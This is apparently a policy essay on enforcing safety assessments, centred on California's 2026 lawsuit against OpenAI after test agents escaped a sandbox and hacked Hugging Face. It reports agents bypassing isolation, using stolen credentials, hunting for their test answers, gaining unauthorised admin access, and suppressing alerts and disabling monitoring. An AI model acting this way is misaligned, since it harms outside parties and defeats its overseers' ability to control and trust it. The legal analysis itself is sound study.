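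A third group of organisations write assessments that are too weak. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to all its British users in April 2023. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that it might order Snap to stop processing data for My AI in the UK until Snap had done a proper assessment.

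Snap then carried out a more thorough review. In May 2024 the ICO announced that the revised assessment complied with the law and that Snap had shown it had put appropriate mitigations in place. The ICO closed the case without a final order or a fine. The threat probably worked because the order would have removed a product from a large market, and Snap could readily do what was needed to avoid it. But the chatbot stayed available throughout, so British teenagers used it for about a year before the ICO was satisfied. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Snap changed the chatbot and how much it changed only the assessment.

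### Stopping, refusing and holding a deposit

A stop order works better than a fixed fine against large companies, because delay costs a company more when the project is worth more. The order also ends when the company fixes the problem, so the company has a reason to fix it quickly, whereas it must pay a fine for past conduct no matter how quickly it reforms.

Stop orders can hurt people who did nothing wrong, which makes officials reluctant to use them. In July 2022 Denmark's data protection regulator banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google Workspace in its schools because the municipality had not dealt adequately with the risks. Teachers and pupils depended on the software, and the regulator suspended the ban in September while the municipality worked on the remaining problems. A badly designed order can also add to the harm. If a regulator stopped all work on a half-built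 pipeline, rain would keep washing soil off the bare slopes, so the order has to let crews continue erosion control.

Officials also have to act early, because a stop order comes too late to prevent much of the harm once gas is ready to flow or a new model's weights are on the internet. Withholding approval avoids this problem, since the company cannot start until it has met the condition. The IAIA wants enforcement to prevent damage as well as repair it, and warns that powers built around repair are poorly suited to assessments meant for prevention. Withholding approval only works, though, if officials properly check that the condition has been met. Two months before the spring floods of 2023, British Columbia's ministers received a briefing note stating that Coastal GasLink was following its plan for stream crossings and had used contingency plans for extreme weather.

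Regulators can also require money in advance. The American rule on replacement wetlands normally requires a financial assurance, such as a bond or an account held by a third party, that can pay for the work if the permit holder doesn't finish it. Suppose the quarry company has to deposit $350,000 before it digs, and gets the money back only when an inspector confirms that the marsh has grown. With fines, the company keeps its $300,000 saving unless someone catches it, whereas it loses the deposit unless it can show that it did the work, so regulators no longer have to find the offenders. The money also remains available if the company goes bankrupt.

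A deposit has to cover the real cost of the work, including inflation, and the inspector must be willing to refuse a refund. Deposits suit measures with a clear price and a clear end, such as replanting a marsh, but not indefinite ones, such as deleting a hospital's data every month.

An AI developer could pay for outside testing in advance through a fund that pays the testers. Cutting the tests short would then save it nothing on fees, but it could still gain the 11 days by releasing early. To remove that advantage, the law would have to forbid the release until the testers had finished.

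## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety assurances

Deposits and release bans require new legislation, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI under two existing laws that apply to any business. One of them, the state's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If a restaurant falsely advertises that it inspects its kitchen every day, the state can sue it for misleading diners, even if no food law requires daily inspections. A developer that publishes a safety assurance and then doesn't follow it may similarly be deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal rule.

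Public nuisance law has been in California's Civil Code since 1872. It covers conduct that interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share. A factory that fills a town with smoke can be a nuisance even if its owner never promised clean air.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. They worked inside a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

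Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from Headwaters Wire, gives the state's figures for the scale of the attack. About 1,200 agents used a message board, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They took some 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Someone checking the agents' activity hourly would have had about 60 chances to notice the attack before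 it ended.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August. It acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. OpenAI and the state therefore agree on much of what the agents did, but disagree about how far OpenAI was to blame and whether its earlier assurances were misleading.

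### From the investigation to the complaint

California considered the attack below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, but it could still investigate under other laws. Bonta announced such an investigation in September and served a subpoena for evidence on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

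A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued OpenAI the day before, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the group's suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

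Bonta filed the state's case against OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on stopping public nuisances.

The state does not appear to be suing under SB 53. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, Vinyas (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, went through the complaint's legal claims and listed only unfair competition and nuisance. The penalties fit that reading, because the state is asking for $2,500 per violation, the unfair competition rate, not the $1 million that SB 53 allows.

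Bonta could probably have used SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice as "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. LawAI, a research institute, expects California to use the same method to enforce a separate law on disclosing AI training data, which has no enforcement clause of its own. The complaint against OpenAI instead cites the alleged nuisance as the underlying violation.

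The state has practical reasons to leave SB 53 out of the lawsuit. To prove that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, it would have to establish what the framework required, which OpenAI has already disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but good faith is generally no defence to a claim of deception under the older law.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This allegation is hard to reconcile with the state's view that the July attack was not reportable, because deception of that kind can require a report even if nobody is hurt. The state may think that the attack did not raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to require one, but it would have to explain why.

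### The allegations and OpenAI's reply

Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He alleges that it deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from models during experiments and training. Doing so is not very damning by itself, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack, but it makes the sandbox and the monitoring much more important. Bonta alleges that the sandbox was "flawed and exploitable", and that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

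He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources. The complaint lists other targets, including databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

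According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, about a third at most.

The last group of allegations concerns the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Large companies often hand over documents in stages, and California sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena. But blog posts are a poor start, because the state could already read them.

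OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

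The claim that the weakness is widespread has some support. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR and similar evaluators have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This is a limited defence, however, because other companies' practices don't make OpenAI's assurances true, and OpenAI could foresee a danger that every laboratory has identified.

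None of this has been tested in court yet. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a report from 23 November, describes the filing but no hearing or ruling. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### Proving that an assurance was deceptive

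To prove deception, the state has to identify a public statement by OpenAI, show that the company's practice differed from it, and show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable person in its audience. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement.

Vague wording protects a company here much as it does under SB 53. OpenAI could argue that "robust" monitoring is a matter of opinion, but a single unmonitored test would disprove a claim that it monitored every test continuously. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised constant oversight of these experiments. The state would be in a strong position if it could show that such a promise covered the kind of training run that OpenAI has since admitted it did not always monitor.

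OpenAI's best defense may be its earlier disclosures, such as its admission in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring came too late to prevent harm. But most ChatGPT users have presumably never opened a system card, so the strength of this defense depends largely on which audience the court considers and what else OpenAI told that audience.

Alleged breaches of internal policies that nobody outside OpenAI had seen could have misled the public only if the company also claimed to follow those policies. The Preparedness Framework is stronger evidence because OpenAI published it, though OpenAI may reply that the framework gives examples of safeguards and does not promise each one.

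OpenAI's silence about the 53 or more undisclosed incidents was not necessarily deceptive. The state would probably have to show that OpenAI implied its list was complete, or that its disclosures were misleading without the rest. It would also need to establish what "lost control" means, because the phrase could cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into another company.

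OpenAI might also argue that the US Constitution protects its safety statements, even mistaken ones, as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered critics of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters about working conditions there. The court held that the Unfair Competition Law could apply because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled before any trial on whether Nike's claims were false. The ruling still helps Bonta because an AI developer describing its own test procedures is in much the same position as Nike.

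In a more unusual argument, as Vinyas summarises it, Bonta treats the agents' impersonation of others and their use of stolen or falsified credentials as fraudulent business acts by OpenAI. A section of the Civil Code in force since January 2026 could help the state, because it prevents a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit's lawsuit relies on this section. But the section only removes a defence, so the state would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

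### Proving that testing was unfair or a nuisance

Two of the state's arguments don't depend on OpenAI having published a safety policy. One is that building highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk is an unfair practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Courts have used more than one test of unfairness, and a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI can point out that testing a model for hacking ability is useful because the results show which safeguards the model needs. The state's better reply is that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a stronger sandbox.

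To prove a public nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, affecting a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

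The lead paint comparison is imperfect because the paint was on the walls of a great many homes, while the July attack hit one company, Hugging Face, which could sue for its own losses. The other incidents make the interference look wider, and the state also argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with a device connected to the internet. That argument could be too broad, since almost any careless software company puts strangers' computers at some risk. A court might accept the claim for past attacks but be more cautious about possible future ones.

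OpenAI may also say that it has fixed the problem, so there is nothing left to stop. Bonta has anticipated this by citing OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Nuisance law partly answers the objection that requiring companies to follow their own frameworks rewards weak promises, because vaguer promises would not make OpenAI's sandbox safer or its testing less of a nuisance. But judges would have to decide what counts as adequate containment, with little precedent and with experts on the two sides who disagree.

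### What a court could order

The size of the civil penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). In a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, however, California judges counted individual misleading communications, and an appeals court in 2022 upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. A court that counted each misleading statement OpenAI made to each customer could also reach a very large total.

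Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI doesn't sell its safety tests. The state would have to estimate how much extra business came from customers' trust in OpenAI's assurances, or from launching models earlier than careful testing would have allowed.

The requests that matter most for follow-through are for an injunction, which would order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, and an abatement order, which would require it to remove the cause of the nuisance. Either could turn a voluntary safeguard into a binding one. For example, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and ended the pause on 1 October, according to the complaint. OpenAI chose both dates. If a judge had ordered the pause, OpenAI would have needed the judge's permission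 to end it, and ignoring the order could have put it in contempt of court.

Vinyas describes the orders Bonta has requested as "somewhat underspecified". If the court only ordered OpenAI to use adequate safeguards, the parties would argue about the vague wording of the order instead of the framework. A more useful order might set requirements that an inspector could check from records. For example, it could forbid hacking tests on any network with a route to the internet, require staff to review alerts within an hour, and require an outside engineer to certify the sandbox before each series of tests.

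Other states, in suits that deal mainly with harm to ChatGPT users, have asked for remedies ranging from mandatory incident disclosure to a halt on new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could matter to a manager who would otherwise expect the company to pay for any breach.

A settlement could include many of the same terms without a trial. The 2012 order against Facebook came from a settlement, and the assessments under it were weak, so Bonta should specify what an assessor must test.

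### Slow courts and quieter companies

Local governments began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. That is an extreme example, but even a two-year case would outlast many generations of AI models. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the lawsuit would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

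Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government body seeks an injunction that a statute specifically allows, and shows that it will probably win, a California court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would no doubt argue that a long halt to its research would cause such harm, so the state would have a better chance with a narrow order on sandboxes and monitoring.

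The lawsuit could also make companies less open. Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including the October report on disabled monitoring and a later research report on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers might therefore advise against publishing anything similar. Nike responded to the 2002 ruling by withholding its next corporate responsibility report, but it published another in 2005, this time with a list of its suppliers' factories.

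SB 53 limits how much large AI developers can withhold by making them publish a framework, but they could still stop volunteering details of incidents. Deception law, however, gives a company a reason to be candid early. If OpenAI had prominently told its customers before July that it did not monitor all its experiments, the state would have a weaker case today. Candour after an incident is riskier because it mostly supplies evidence against the company. Legislators could protect prompt incident reports from use in penalty cases, as American aviation regulators do to some extent for pilots who quickly report unintentional mistakes.

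### Proposals to change the law

In August 2026, between the attack and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request may be sincere, but it is also in the company's interest. With a specific rule, OpenAI would know in advance what it had to do, whereas under nuisance law a judge decides that after the event. The rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which would address its complaint about being singled out.

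The July attack suggests that SB 53's reporting requirement most needs strengthening. Legislators could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, regardless of the damage or whether the model deceived anyone. Under that rule, the state might have learned of other break-ins as they happened, without a subpoena. The power to inspect test environments would also help, since Bonta's office has had to rely heavily on what OpenAI chose to hand over.

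Bonta and a state senator have announced a bill that would introduce "speed limits" for AI. If the state sets the limits itself, a developer could not avoid them by writing a weaker framework. But legislators would have to choose a measure, such as computing power or test scores, and developers would soon learn to stay just below the limit. A fixed limit also might not have prevented the July attack, which came from models that OpenAI had already built and was trying to test.

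New duties would normally apply only to later conduct, so OpenAI would still be accountable for its assurances from before July 2026 under the laws in force when it gave them.
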